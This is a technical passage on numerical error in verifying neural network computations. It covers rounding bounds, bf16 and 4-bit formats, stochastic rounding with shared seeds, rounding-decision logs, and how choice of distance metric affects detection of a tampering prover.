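For bf16, nu is 16, so the formula for γ_n gives 16/(1 − 16), a negative number. The derivation requires nu to be below 1, and Connolly and colleagues point out that nu exceeds 1 beyond 256 terms in bf16 and beyond 2,048 in fp16. Other proofs avoid this condition, but their bounds are still large. The probabilistic bound still holds formally, but it is too loose to be useful because it allows an error almost twice as large as A.

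Such errors can happen. Suppose a machine adds 4,096 ones from left to right in bf16. The total reaches 256, where neighbouring bf16 numbers are 2 apart. The next sum, 257, lies halfway between 256 and 258, and the usual rule for ties rounds it back to 256, so the total stays there. A machine that adds the same ones in pairs gets exactly 4,096. If the specification allows bf16 totals in any order, both answers are valid, and a tolerance wide enough to accept both would catch very little tampering.

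According to Shi, matrix kernels typically avoid this by adding in fp32, although they store their inputs and outputs in 16-bit formats. The additions then contribute an error of at most about 0.00024·A, and if the output is bf16, the final rounding adds up to 0.0039·|s|. A verifier therefore needs to know the formats of both the running total and the stored numbers.

### Why two honest runs can differ by twice the bound

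These bounds limit the distance between one run and the exact answer, but a verifier compares two runs. If B is the bound, the reported result y and the re-run ŷ each lie within B of s. They may lie on opposite sides, so

|y − ŷ| ≤ |y − s| + |s − ŷ| ≤ 2B.

For the fp32 example, the tolerance becomes 4.9 × 10^-4·A in the worst case, or 3.1 × 10^-5·A with λ = 4. The failure probability doubles to about 0.0013 because either run may exceed its bound. If the two parties use different formats, the tolerance is the sum of their separate bounds.

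A verifier can avoid most of the doubling by re-running the operator in 64-bit arithmetic. Its own error is then at most about 5 × 10^-13·A, so the tolerance is little more than the prover's B. However, two runs in the same format often share some rounding errors, which cancel when the verifier subtracts one result from the other. With a 64-bit re-run, these errors remain in the difference.

### Cancellation

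Both bounds are multiples of A, the sum of the absolute values of the terms, and A can be far larger than the result. Each rounding error is proportional to the running total when it occurs, so if the total grows large and then shrinks, the errors made while it was large remain.

Ipsen and Zhou give an example in which the terms alternate between −w and +w. With 4,097 terms, the exact sum is −w, while A is 4,097w. The worst-case bound in fp32 is about 1.0w, as large as the magnitude of the sum. The bound with λ = 4 still allows an error of 6% of that magnitude. The actual error depends on the order of addition. A machine that adds the terms in the given order makes no error, because its running total only switches between −w and 0. One that adds all the positive terms first reaches 2,048w and may round many times along the way.

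With unequal terms, the exact sum can be arbitrarily close to zero while the rounding error stays about the same, so the relative error has no upper limit. Higham and Mary show that even for random terms with mean zero, the ratio of A to |s| grows at least as fast as √n, and can be far larger. A verifier who allows each entry of a matrix product a fixed percentage of its own value will eventually reject an honest entry that happens to be near zero. Allowing each entry a multiple of its own A is safer. The verifier can compute every A with one more matrix product, using the absolute values of the inputs.

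### Where the random model breaks down

Ordinary rounding produces the same errors every time a machine runs the same input with the same kernel and chip settings, provided these fix the order of addition. The failure probability of 0.00067 therefore describes a model of rounding, and Shi stresses that it does not predict how often repeated runs will fail. If an honest prover's error exceeds the probabilistic bound on one input, it will do so each time the prover repeats that computation, so repetition adds no evidence against the prover.

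Higham and Mary accept that the assumptions are false in detail, but they quote the numerical analyst William Kahan, who argued that a random model can still usefully describe errors that aren't random. The model is useful when the last digits of the inputs are irregular enough, and Higham and Mary found two cases where it isn't.

In the first case, all the terms are equal. Floating-point numbers are evenly spaced between one power of two and the next, so repeatedly adding the same amount produces the same rounding error each time. The total error grows in proportion to n, and a larger λ helps only until n grows further. The second case is a very long sum of positive numbers. Eventually the total is so large that new terms are lost to rounding, as in the bf16 example, and each lost term pushes the error in the same direction. With 100 million random fp32 terms, the error began to outgrow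 the bound after about a million terms. In half precision, this starts at around 10,000 terms.

A single rounding error can also add up if the computation reuses the rounded number. Shi multiplies 4,096 ones by 1 + 3 × 2^-9, which bf16 rounds up by 2^-9, and adds up the products. The exact total is 4,120, but the computed total is 4,128. An error model that treats the 4,096 errors as independent allows an error of only 1.42, so it would reject every honest run that the verifier compares against a more exact reference. It would not reject a run compared against another bf16 run, because both would get 4,128.

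Padding, masks and blank parts of an image can put repeated values into a network. A client might even submit such inputs to discredit an honest prover. The worst-case bound still holds for these inputs, so a verifier could use the probabilistic bound as a first screen and reject outright only results that exceed the worst-case bound.

### Tensor cores do not round to nearest

Everything so far assumes that the machine rounds each result to the nearest available number, but tensor cores cut off the digits that do not fit in their internal total. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) also reports this. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) cites experiments that measured the width of the total as 24 bits on NVIDIA's V100, 25 on the A100 and 26 on the H100. The A100 and H100 widths are each one bit more than Badash and colleagues found, perhaps because the two groups count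 the bits differently.

Cutting off digits has two effects on the bounds. A single step can lose up to a whole gap between neighbouring numbers, where rounding to nearest loses at most half. The loss is also always towards zero, so in a sum of positive terms the errors no longer average out and the √n bound loses its justification. Shi measured this bias on an A100 and on a newer RTX PRO 6000, and uses a worst-case formula for both:

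error ≤ (n + 2n/b) · 2u · A,

where b is the number of products the chip adds at once, and n is a multiple of b. The measurements fitted b = 8 on the A100 and b = 16 on the other chip. For 4,096 terms the bound is then about 6.1 × 10^-4·A and 5.5 × 10^-4·A. Both figures are more than twice the γ_n of ordinary fp32 arithmetic and roughly 40 times the probabilistic bound with λ = 4.

The formula gives a valid bound only if the hardware behaves as the formula assumes. An earlier version failed a stress test on the A100, in which one product was huge and many others were tiny. The chip dropped the tiny products, and the error reached 1.97 times the maximum the formula allowed. With the revised formula, the error stayed within the bound in all 240 configurations tested, but no test of this kind can rule out a worse input. Yao and colleagues assume rounding to nearest, which suits the ordinary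 fp32 kernels they ran, but a verifier could not safely apply their formulas to tensor cores.

### Why bounds fail across many layers

Ideally, a verifier would have one bound for the network's final output, which would require following each layer's error through all the layers after it. *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference* (2025) sets out the steps. The error from the previous layer combines with the rounding error of the new matrix product. The bound then multiplies both by the layer's condition numbers, which measure how much a small relative change in the input can grow in the output. Finally, the activation function (the simple nonlinear step after the matrix product) adds its own rounding error.

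As a simplified case, suppose that every layer adds a relative error e and multiplies the error it receives by K. After L layers the bound is

e · (1 + K + K² + … + K^(L−1)).

With e = 2.4 × 10^-4 and 32 layers, the bound is just 0.8% of the size of the output when K = 1. It rises to about 210 times the size of the output when K = 1.5, and about a million times when K = 2. Using the probabilistic value of e makes these bounds only 16 times smaller.

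K is usually above 1. Some activation functions don't magnify relative errors. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the relative error of positive numbers unchanged. But a matrix product with heavy cancellation can magnify relative errors by the ratio of A to |s|. Transformers, the networks behind language models, also have residual connections, which add each block's input to its output. If a block can magnify a change in its input by a factor of up to M, the limit for the whole step is 1 + M, because the residual connection adds the original change to the block's output. Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025) note in *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* that the limit for such a network grows with depth as the product of the limits for its blocks.

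The true error rarely grows like this. The bound is accurate only if the error leaving every layer points in the direction that the next layer stretches most. Yao and colleagues found that differences between GPUs stayed nearly constant with depth. An experiment in *LAMP* (Budzinskiy, Gloser and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that a few sums cause most of the error, whereas a chained bound has to assume the worst for every sum. They simulated a language model, GPT-2 XL, with low-precision totals for the inner products in its attention operator, then recomputed in fp32 the 0.9% of those products whose errors the following softmax would magnify most. This brought the output as close to the full fp32 version as adding three binary digits to every total would have. Recomputing the same number of randomly chosen products had no effect.

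Yao and colleagues therefore bound each operator's error separately. Once a dispute has narrowed to a single operator, both parties agree on its inputs, so the bound has to cover only the rounding errors inside that operator, not those from earlier layers. For this to work, the prover must be able to produce the intermediate values, and the verifier must check separately that those values came from the declared computation.

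## How low-precision formats and stochastic rounding widen honest differences

A kernel usually computes sums in fp32 and then rounds the result to fewer bits, which saves memory and speeds up the next matrix product. This rounding removes most honest differences but makes the few that remain much larger.

### Formats from 32 bits down to 4

Shi lists the formats in current GPU kernels, from fp32 down to 4 bits. The gaps in the table follow from the unit roundoff.

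| Format | Unit roundoff (u) | Gap between 1 and the next number | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 2^-24 (0.000006%) | 0.00000012 | running totals, row statistics |
| fp16 | 2^-11 (0.05%) | 0.00098 | activations, weights |
| bf16 | 2^-8 (0.4%) | 0.0078 | activations, weights |
| FP8, E4M3 | 2^-4 (6%) | 0.125 | matrix inputs, gradients |
| FP8, E5M2 | 2^-3 (12.5%) | 0.25 | matrix inputs, gradients |
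| 4-bit, E2M1 | 2^-2 (25%) | 0.5 | matrix inputs, in scaled blocks |

In the last three names, the digit after E is the number of exponent bits and the digit after M is the number of fraction bits. E2M1 has only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. To cover a useful range, 4-bit formats group numbers into blocks and multiply each block by a shared scale. MXFP4 uses blocks of 32 numbers and a power-of-two scale. NVFP4, NVIDIA's version, uses blocks of 16, an E4M3 scale for each block and an fp32 scale for the whole tensor.

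Shi uses the term precision plan for the list of places where a computation rounds and the format it rounds to at each. A typical plan for a normalization kernel is to load bf16 inputs, do the arithmetic in fp32 and store the output in bf16. The plan doesn't fix the order of addition. But if a kernel splits a sum and stores the partial sums in a lower-precision format, it rounds more often than the plan allows, so the specification must include those extra roundings.

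### How storing a result enlarges a small difference

Suppose two honest runs compute the same fp32 sum and get results between 1 and 2 that differ by 0.000001. In this range, bf16 numbers are 2^-7 apart, or 0.0078. A rounding boundary lies halfway between each pair of neighbours, and the runs store different numbers only if a boundary falls between their two results. If the sums are spread evenly over the range, the probability of this is

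0.000001 / 0.0078125 ≈ 0.00013.

In a flip, a rounding boundary falls between the two runs' results, and the stored numbers differ by 0.0078, about 7,800 times the original difference. In all other cases, both runs store the same number and the difference disappears.

In an example from Srivastava and colleagues, 10.02, 13.162813 and 0.2 are added in fp32 in two different orders, and each result is rounded to fp16. The exact sum is less than a millionth above the midpoint between two adjacent fp16 numbers. One order gives 23.390625 after rounding, and the other gives 23.375.

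A vector of 4,096 such bf16 values will contain 0.52 flips on average. If flips occur independently, about 59% of vectors will match exactly, 31% will have one flip and 10% will have more. The average difference per element is still 0.000001, because flips are rare enough to offset their size. But the root-mean-square difference, which determines the L2 distance, rises from 0.000001 to 0.000088.

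This makes calibration harder. A verifier who tests three of these vectors has a 21% chance of seeing no difference, and might then set the tolerance to zero. The problem is worse in coarser formats such as E4M3, where the same fp32 difference would flip only one element in 125,000 but change it by 0.125.

In block formats, the scale can also round differently between honest runs. NVFP4 sets each block's scale from the block's largest value and rounds it to E4M3, where neighbouring numbers are mostly 7–13% apart. If the scale rounds to a neighbouring number and the 4-bit codes stay the same, all 16 values in the block change by the same percentage as the scale.

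Flips also cause more flips in later layers. Suppose a flip changes one input to a matrix product by 0.0078, and that input is multiplied by weights of about 0.02. Each output then changes by about 0.00016, which is 2% of the bf16 gap if the outputs also lie between 1 and 2. About 2% of the outputs will therefore flip, or 82 out of 4,096.

### Storage or arithmetic?

In *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the error in language model inference comes from storing results in 16 bits and how much from the arithmetic inside kernels. They first examined the instructions that the main kernels execute on an A100 and found that most of these kernels did their arithmetic in fp32, even when their inputs and outputs were bf16.

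Zhu and colleagues then ran each operator in three ways on the same recorded inputs. The first used pure fp32 as the reference, and the second used the ordinary bf16 kernel. The third rounded the inputs and outputs to bf16 but did everything in between in fp32, so its error came only from storage. By comparing the three, they estimated the share of the bf16 kernel's squared error that came from arithmetic, which was negligible for nearly every kind of kernel.

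Attention was the exception, for two reasons. Its kernel combines several stages and loses some precision by rounding the intermediate results between them. The version they tested is also written in Triton, a language for GPU kernels, whose matrix product switches to TF32 unless the programmer disables it, and TF32 has only as many fraction bits as fp16. A specification of just "fp32" could therefore leave two honest parties running attention at different precisions.

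Zhu and colleagues also measured the effect on whole models. They ran five models with 8 to 32 billion weights on an A100, an H100 and AMD's MI300X, using 4,500 medical, legal and financial questions. The table gives the range across models, averaged over the three chips. An answer counts as changed if it differs from the one an H100 produces in fp32.

| Format | Mean squared error in the last hidden layer | Changed answers |
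|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 1.3–4.6 × 10^-3 | 8.0–16.5% |
| fp16 | 2.6–8.5 × 10^-5 | 3.8–6.0% |
| TF32 | 1.2–4.9 × 10^-5 | 2.0–3.8% |
| fp32 | 1.4–6.9 × 10^-10 | 0–0.01% |
| HEAL | 1.0–6.5 × 10^-8 | 0.06–0.10% |

The first two rows support the claim about storage. The unit roundoff of bf16 is eight times that of fp16, so if storage caused all the error, the squared error would be about 64 times larger with bf16. For the five models, it was 23 to 54 times larger. If fp32 arithmetic caused most of the error, changing the storage format would have made little difference.

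Zhu and colleagues' remedy, HEAL, stores the inputs to attention as 16-bit integers with a shared scale, which wastes fewer bits than a floating-point format. For other matrix products, it splits each activation into two fp16 numbers, a main part and a remainder, and multiplies both. With HEAL, generating a token takes 1.7 to 2.2 times as long as in bf16, compared with 4.2 to 13.1 times for full fp32.

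A verifier usually compares two runs in the same format. The arithmetic creates a small initial difference between them, and storage turns it into flips. If both runs did identical arithmetic, they would also make identical storage errors, and their results would match. Zhu and colleagues therefore go too far, for a verifier's purposes, in concluding that non-reproducibility across different hardware "is not a computation problem". They measured the distance from an fp32 reference, not the difference between two runs in the same format. For the same reason, the 8–16.5% of changed answers in bf16 does not measure how often two honest bf16 providers would disagree.

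Compressing only the weights adds no new rounding of this kind, because both parties load the same compressed weights. Zhu and colleagues tested models with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations on 1,273 medical questions, comparing each with an fp32 run of the same compressed model. Between 4.4% and 14.5% of the answers changed, a similar share to that for uncompressed models on the larger set of questions. So a provider who declares 4-bit weights doesn't obviously need a wider tolerance, though one who rounds activations to 4 bits during the run probably does.

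### Stochastic rounding

Ordinary rounding always sends the same number to the same neighbour. Stochastic rounding chooses between the two neighbours at random, and the closer one is more likely. Croci, Fasi and colleagues (2022), in *Stochastic rounding*, illustrate it with one-digit decimal arithmetic. Ordinary rounding turns 1 + 0.1 into 1. Stochastic rounding gives 1 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1, so the average result is 1.1, the exact answer. In general, if a and b are the neighbours below and above x, the probability of rounding up is

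q = (x − a) / (b − a).

Stochastic rounding helps when a computation adds many small amounts to a large one. Adding 4,096 ones in bf16 gets stuck at 256 under ordinary rounding, but the expected total under stochastic rounding is 4,096, because 257 rounds up to 258 half the time. Training has the same problem when the update to a weight is less than half the gap to the next representable number, because ordinary rounding discards the update.

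A single stochastic rounding can be off by almost the whole gap between adjacent representable numbers, so the worst-case bounds for sums use 2u in place of u. But the errors average out, and Connolly and colleagues proved that the smaller bound, which grows with √n, holds for stochastic rounding without any assumption about the data. They also note that rounding the same number twice can give different results, and that the larger of two numbers can round to the smaller result.

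These guarantees assume ideal random numbers. *Probabilistic error analysis of limited-precision stochastic rounding* (2024) shows that when each rounding uses only a few random bits, the result is slightly biased and the errors lose the property that Connolly and colleagues relied on, though bounds of a similar form still hold. The number of random bits also affects which way a value rounds, so the prover and verifier must use the same number.

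According to *Quartet II* (2026), every existing method for training in 4-bit floating point uses stochastic rounding. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes training a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens. Most of the model's matrix products took NVFP4 inputs, while attention, 16% of the linear layers and the master copy of the weights stayed in higher precision. NVIDIA rounded gradients stochastically but rounded weights and activations to nearest, because stochastic rounding increases the error in the forward pass.

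NVIDIA found stochastic rounding of gradients essential for this model, and training got worse when it was switched off partway through. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports a smaller effect for a different NVFP4 method, whose loss gap relative to bf16 training grew from 0.59% to 0.66% without stochastic rounding. Because stochastic rounding helped in both cases, a verifier who checks 4-bit training should expect to encounter it.

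### Re-running with and without the random seed

Computers generate the random numbers for stochastic rounding from a seed. If the prover doesn't reveal the seed, the verifier has to round with different random numbers. Two independent roundings of the same value disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), where q is the probability of rounding up. This averages one third when values are spread evenly between neighbouring representable numbers. About a third of the elements then differ by the full gap between those neighbours, even if both parties use the same chip and do identical arithmetic up to that point.

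The prover can avoid this by committing to the seed, which means fixing it before the run in a way the verifier can check later. With the same seed, both parties draw the same random number r between 0 and 1 for each element. Each rounds up if its value lies more than a fraction r of the way from the lower neighbour to the upper one, so both use the same randomly placed rounding boundary.

If their values are identical, they always round the same way. If the values differ by a small amount d and the gap is g, the rounding boundary falls between them with probability d/g, as in ordinary rounding. The table shows this for the earlier vector of 4,096 values, stored in bf16.

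| Rounding | Values before rounding | Chance that an element differs | Average number of differing elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| To nearest | differ by 0.000001 | 0.00013 | 0.5 |
| Stochastic, different seeds | identical | 0.33 | 1,365 |
| Stochastic, same seed | identical | 0 | 0 |
| Stochastic, same seed | differ by 0.000001 | 0.00013 | 0.5 |

Sharing the seed removes nearly all of the extra spread, but the verifier still needs a tolerance for flips unless the arithmetic also matches exactly. These flips are large in 4-bit formats, where a scaled gradient of about 5 can round to 4 in one run and 6 in the other.

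The same seed doesn't always produce the same random numbers on different GPUs. Srivastava and colleagues ran PyTorch's random number generator with the same seed on five types of GPU, and all five gave identical results for up to 40,960 numbers at a time. At 40,961 an older GPU, the T40, deviated, and at 69,633 the RTX 2080 Ti did too. The generator works in parallel for long requests, and how it divides the work depends on the chip. The researchers solved this by requesting at most 40,960 numbers at a time and joining the pieces. A specification should therefore fix the generator and how it assigns numbers to elements, as well as the seed.

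### Logging the rounding decisions

Srivastava and colleagues designed a way to remove flips when prover and verifier use different GPUs. The prover trains in 64-bit arithmetic (fp64) and rounds every layer's output to fp32 in both the forward and backward passes, so differences between GPUs should mainly affect the digits that rounding removes. In their tests, rounding alone didn't stop the runs from diverging, because a few values lie so close to a rounding boundary that the two GPUs round them differently.

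So the prover also logs whether it rounded each value near a rounding boundary up or down. The verifier repeats the computation in fp64 and rounds to fp32. If the prover rounded a logged value the other way, the verifier switches to the prover's choice. Both parties then continue from the same fp32 number, so the difference can't grow.

The prover must not record a rounding direction for every value. Suppose its result lies just below an fp32 number and rounds up to it, while the verifier's lies just above the same number and rounds down to it. The two already agree, but if the verifier were told to round up, it would move to the next number and create an error. The prover therefore writes "ignore" for any value within a threshold distance of the number it rounds to. The threshold depends on how much results can differ between GPUs. It was 0.305 of the gap between fp32 numbers for convolutions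 and 0.499 for normalization layers, where it nearly reached the rounding boundary at 0.5.

The tests used three NVIDIA GPUs, the A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti. ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, was trained from scratch, and GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights, was fine-tuned on Shakespeare. With the log, every pair of GPUs produced exactly the same weights, so the verifier could compare checkpoint fingerprints and set the tolerance to zero.

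For ResNet-50, the verifier made about 25 corrections per training step, out of some 456 million logged values, and for GPT-2 about 21 out of 92 million. Srivastava and colleagues also tried rounding to fewer bits than fp32. Each bit removed doubles the gap, which should halve the number of flips. The corrections for ResNet-50 fell from 25 to 12, then 5, then about 4, and then to none. The counts for GPT-2 were less regular but also reached zero. Test loss barely changed even with six bits removed. Rounding that produced no flips in these tests could still produce one on other data, so the log is still needed.

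| Cost per training step | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed log | 96 MB | 20 MB |
| Time without rounding or logging | 24 s | 8 s |
| Prover's time | 28 s | 11 s |
| Verifier's time | 31 s | 13.5 s |

Saving all of GPT-2's weights at every step would take 2.78 GB, about 140 times as much as the log. ResNet-50 is a small model, but at 96 MB per step its log would still reach about 7.5 terabytes over 100 passes through the training images. The baseline times seem to leave out only the rounding and the writing to disk, so the measured overhead may not include the extra time that fp64 arithmetic takes. Srivastava and colleagues did not test training spread over several GPUs.

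A dishonest prover could also lie in the log, but Srivastava and colleagues argue that this would only let it choose among models that differ in a few close rounding decisions. They found that changing the GPU moved the final weights by a distance of 1.1, while changing the order of the training data moved them by 133. However, the correction step in their published algorithm doesn't check whether the verifier's own value is near a rounding boundary, so a prover could shift many values by one fp32 step each. The verifier should refuse corrections to values that aren't near one.

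Later work has mostly tried to make the arithmetic identical, which removes the need for a log. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) introduces kernels that add numbers in the same order on every GPU. Large matrix products took less than 30% longer than with NVIDIA's standard kernels, and training and inference with a 1-billion-weight Llama model each took about 60% longer on an A100. Srivastava and Boneh later worked with Badash and colleagues on the program that imitates tensor cores. It requires neither a log nor any change to the prover's kernels.

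*OPEN-1B* (2026) extends a fixed order of additions to training on many GPUs. The order covers additions within each kernel, across the batches that one GPU processes in turn, among the GPUs of one machine and between machines. An auditor can therefore replay the work one GPU at a time and reproduce the run bit for bit. Computing fingerprints during training lowered the speed on one machine by about 5%, from 42,100 to 40,000 tokens per second. If a 4-bit training run fixed its order of additions in the same way, a shared seed and random number generator would be enough to reproduce its stochastic rounding exactly, because the values before rounding would be identical.

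## Choosing a distance between two results

The acceptance rule d(y, ŷ) ≤ δ does not specify the distance d. Two copies of a model's weights can differ in billions of places, and a distance reduces these differences to one number, or at most a few, which always loses information. A prover can tamper with whatever the distance ignores without being caught, however small the tolerance is.

### The common distances

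Let y and ŷ be vectors of n numbers, and let e_i = y_i − ŷ_i be their difference in place i. The length of a vector x is ‖x‖ = √(x_1² + … + x_n²).

| Distance | How to compute it | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| l1 | Add up the absolute differences | Signs, and whether a few entries differ or all of them |
| l2 | ‖y − ŷ‖ | Signs and positions |
| l∞ | Take the largest absolute difference | Every entry except one |
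| Mean difference | Add up the signed differences and divide by n | Everything that cancels |
| Cosine | 1 − (y · ŷ) / (‖y‖ ‖ŷ‖) | Overall scale |
| Relative norm | ‖y − ŷ‖ / ‖ŷ‖ | Absolute size, signs and positions |
| atol + rtol | Check that every absolute difference is at most atol + rtol × the absolute value of ŷ_i | Signs, and how many entries come close to the limit |
| Units in the last place | Count the representable numbers from ŷ_i to y_i | The absolute size of the difference |
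| Percentile curve | Sort the absolute or relative differences and read off chosen percentiles | Signs and positions |
| Random projection | ‖P(y − ŷ)‖ for a random matrix P | Differences in directions that P ignores |

The standard comparison functions in PyTorch and NumPy use the atol + rtol rule. The relative tolerance, rtol, matters most for large entries, and the absolute tolerance, atol, matters most for entries near zero. In any relative measure, the verifier should divide by its own result, because a dishonest prover could inflate the reported one. A percentile curve keeps more information than a single number, so the verifier can limit typical and extreme differences separately, as Yao and colleagues do for each operator.

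Random projection is useful when a result is too large to store or send. Both parties multiply their vectors by the same random matrix P, which has k perpendicular rows of length 1, and compare only the k products. Here k is much smaller than n, the number of entries in each vector. Since Py − Pŷ = P(y − ŷ), the comparison depends only on the difference between the vectors. Projection multiplies the squared length of this difference by k/n on average, so the verifier can scale it back up to estimate the l2 distance. The relative error of the estimated squared length is roughly √(2/k), or 25% for k = 32. Karvonen and colleagues, who compare activations this way, rely on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees that random projections approximately preserve distances. A prover who knows P in advance could hide a change in a direction that P maps to zero. Drawing P after the prover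 has committed to its result is safer, but the prover must then keep the full vector until the check.

### Judging a distance by its honest spread

A distance is good when tampering moves it far relative to its own honest spread. One rough measure is

(distance for the altered run − average honest distance) / standard deviation of the honest distances.

Suppose a network has a million weights, and an honest re-run adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10^-6 to each one. The l2 distance between the two results is then about √1,000,000 × 10^-6 = 0.001. One dishonest prover changes a single weight by 5 × 10^-4, and another adds 10^-6 to every weight. The table also includes an honest prover whose GPU is twice as noisy. The last row gives the typical absolute value of the mean difference.

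| Distance | Honest | Honest, noisier GPU | One weight changed | Every weight shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.80 | 1.17 |
| l2 | 0.00100 | 0.00200 | 0.00112 | 0.00141 |
| l∞ | 0.000005 | 0.00001 | 0.0005 | 0.000006 |
| Mean difference | 10^-9 | 2 × 10^-9 | 10^-9 | 10^-6 |

Changing one weight raises l2 by 12% and l∞ about a hundredfold. If the verifier knew the noise level exactly, the 12% rise would be enough to detect the change. With this many weights, l2 has a standard deviation of only about 7 × 10^-7 between honest runs, so the rise is about 170 standard deviations. But if honest noise varies twofold between GPUs, honest values of l2 range from 0.001 to 0.002, and the altered run's l2 falls within that range. The verifier can then detect the change only from l∞, which at 0.0005 is 50 times the largest honest difference on the noisier GPU.

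When every weight is shifted, l∞ rises by less than a fifth, which makes it nearly useless for detecting the change. The l1 distance rises by 46% and l2 by 41%, but twofold variation between GPUs would again hide these increases. The mean difference moves by about 1,000 of its standard deviations, or 500 on the noisier GPU, because averaging nearly cancels independent errors but preserves a common shift.

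The advantage of l∞ also depends on how the parties store the weights. Around 0.02, neighbouring bf16 numbers are 0.00012 apart. If both parties round such weights to bf16, the noise in this example will make about 6,500 of the million weights round to a neighbouring number. The l∞ distance between honest results then rises to 0.00012, and the distance caused by tampering is four times as large instead of a hundred times.

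In *TTrace*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025) applied a poor distance and a good one to the same real bug. They test programs that spread training over many GPUs by comparing them with a simpler program on one GPU. Developers usually compare the training loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. With this bug, the loss took 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes of training, to differ by 3%. Jiang and colleagues instead compared individual activations and gradients by their relative norm, and found the bug after one step, in 54 seconds. Correct programs differed by about as much as a single bf16 rounding error, while bugs caused differences around 100 times larger. The choice of layers to compare also mattered, because the bug was in the network's first layer and its effect was large in the next few layers before later ones absorbed it.

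Honest re-runs can differ more for one model than for another, even on the same hardware. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) describes a check on embeddings, the lists of numbers that search systems use to represent texts. The store keeps each number as an 8-bit code. The verifier recomputes the number and accepts a neighbouring code only if its own value lies within a set margin of the boundary between the two codes. The smallest tested margin that accepted every honest embedding was 3 × 10^-7 for MiniLM and 3 × 10^-6 for BGE-M3, both on a PC with an NVIDIA GPU and on an Apple M2. A single margin wide enough for both models would therefore be ten times wider than MiniLM needs.

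A standard deviation can be a poor summary of the honest spread if a few honest runs are far from the rest. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) reports l1 distances among 480 runs on 24 H200s, measured to try to tell individual GPUs apart. Runs on the same GPU were generally closer together than runs on different GPUs, but occasionally two runs on one GPU differed a lot. A verifier should therefore consider both the typical and the largest honest distances.

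### Very large and very small activations

A few activations in a language model can be 1,000 to 10,000 times larger than typical ones in the same layer, according to *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025). In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found values of around 400 in LLaMA-3.2-1B, whose activation vectors have 2,048 entries. They measure a vector's concentration by each entry's share of its squared length, v_i² / ‖v‖². If one of the 2,048 entries is 400 and the rest are about 1, the large entry accounts for 98.7% of the squared length.

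In that vector, honest noise in the large entry can outweigh differences in all the other entries when distance is measured by l2. Neighbouring bf16 numbers near 400 are 2 apart, so moving the large entry by one bf16 step produces an l2 distance of 2, while moving all the other entries by one step of 0.0078 produces only 0.35. The large entry also inflates the denominator of the relative norm. If a prover changed every other entry by 10%, the relative norm would be just 1.1%.

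The verifier can compare the largest entries separately, or divide each difference by that entry's spread across honest runs before combining them. In the example Mao and colleagues plot, only the first token had such large activations, so leaving that token out would also help. Doing so would lose little evidence, because these extreme values can stay nearly constant whatever the input.

Elementwise relative error works poorly for the smallest entries. Ong and colleagues compared the last-layer activations from generating a token with those from re-processing the finished text, for 2,000 queries to Llama-3.1-8B. The exponents matched for 99.5% of the 128 largest values in each query, but for 91.5% of all 4,096 values. In 16,071 cases the exponents differed by 100 or more, and all but six of these were in the smaller half of the values. They trace such errors to cancellation, which can leave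 an exact zero in one run and a small remainder in the other.

Relative error is therefore unreliable here, as it is for any sum with heavy cancellation. Counting units in the last place doesn't help, since bf16 has 128 steps between 1 and 2 but about 15,000 between 0 and 0.001. The verifier can add an absolute tolerance, which for a sum should grow with A, the sum of the terms' absolute values. It can also compare only the largest values, as Ong and colleagues do, but it will then miss tampering that affects only the small ones.

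### Scale and correlated noise

Cosine distance cannot detect a change of scale. Multiplying every logit by 1.1 has the same effect as lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.91, but the cosine distance between the original and scaled logits is 0.

Cosine distance is also insensitive to small differences, because it grows with their square. If the relative norm is r, the cosine distance is at most about r²/2. In the million-weight example, with weights around 0.02, the relative norm is 5 × 10^-5 and the cosine distance is about 10^-9. In fp32 the verifier would probably get 0, since the nearest number below 1 is 6 × 10^-8 away. A verifier who uses cosine distance should compute it in fp64 and also compare the lengths of the two vectors.

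Correlated noise weakens the mean difference. The figure of 1,000 standard deviations assumed that errors in different weights are independent. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, and each error has standard deviation σ, the variance of the mean is

(σ²/n) · (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For a million weights, a correlation of 0.01 makes the standard deviation 100 times larger, so the same shift is only 10 standard deviations. Honest runs can easily produce such correlations, for instance when a rounding difference changes the scale factor of a whole block.

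Two chips can also differ in a consistent direction. Because tensor cores cut off digits, the mean difference between their results and those of a kernel that rounds to nearest may not be zero, even when both runs are honest. The verifier should therefore measure the spread of each distance over complete honest runs. Calculating the spread from the noise in single weights, with a formula that assumes independence, can lead the verifier to wrongly accuse an honest prover of tampering.

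### Comparisons on the same runs

Few studies try several distances on the same runs. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) did so for honest training in *Proof-of-Learning*. They trained a ResNet-20 image classifier, re-ran the training from saved checkpoints and recorded the largest distance between the original and re-run weights. They divided this by the distance between two independently trained models, so 0 means perfect agreement and 1 means the re-run is no closer to the original than an unrelated model.

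| Distance | One step | Whole training run | Whole run, deterministic operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 0.001 | 0.974 | 0.582 |
| l2 | 0.001 | 0.955 | 0.569 |
| l∞ | 0.001 | 0.769 | 0.307 |
| Cosine | 0.000 | 0.914 | 0.460 |

Over one step, all four distances put the honest re-run far closer to the original than an unrelated model. Over the whole run, all four leave little room for a tolerance. Using PyTorch's deterministic operations gives more room, but it is still limited. The l∞ distance looks best, but it depends only on the weight that differs most, and its reported uncertainty between unrelated models was 10%, compared with 0.3% for l2.

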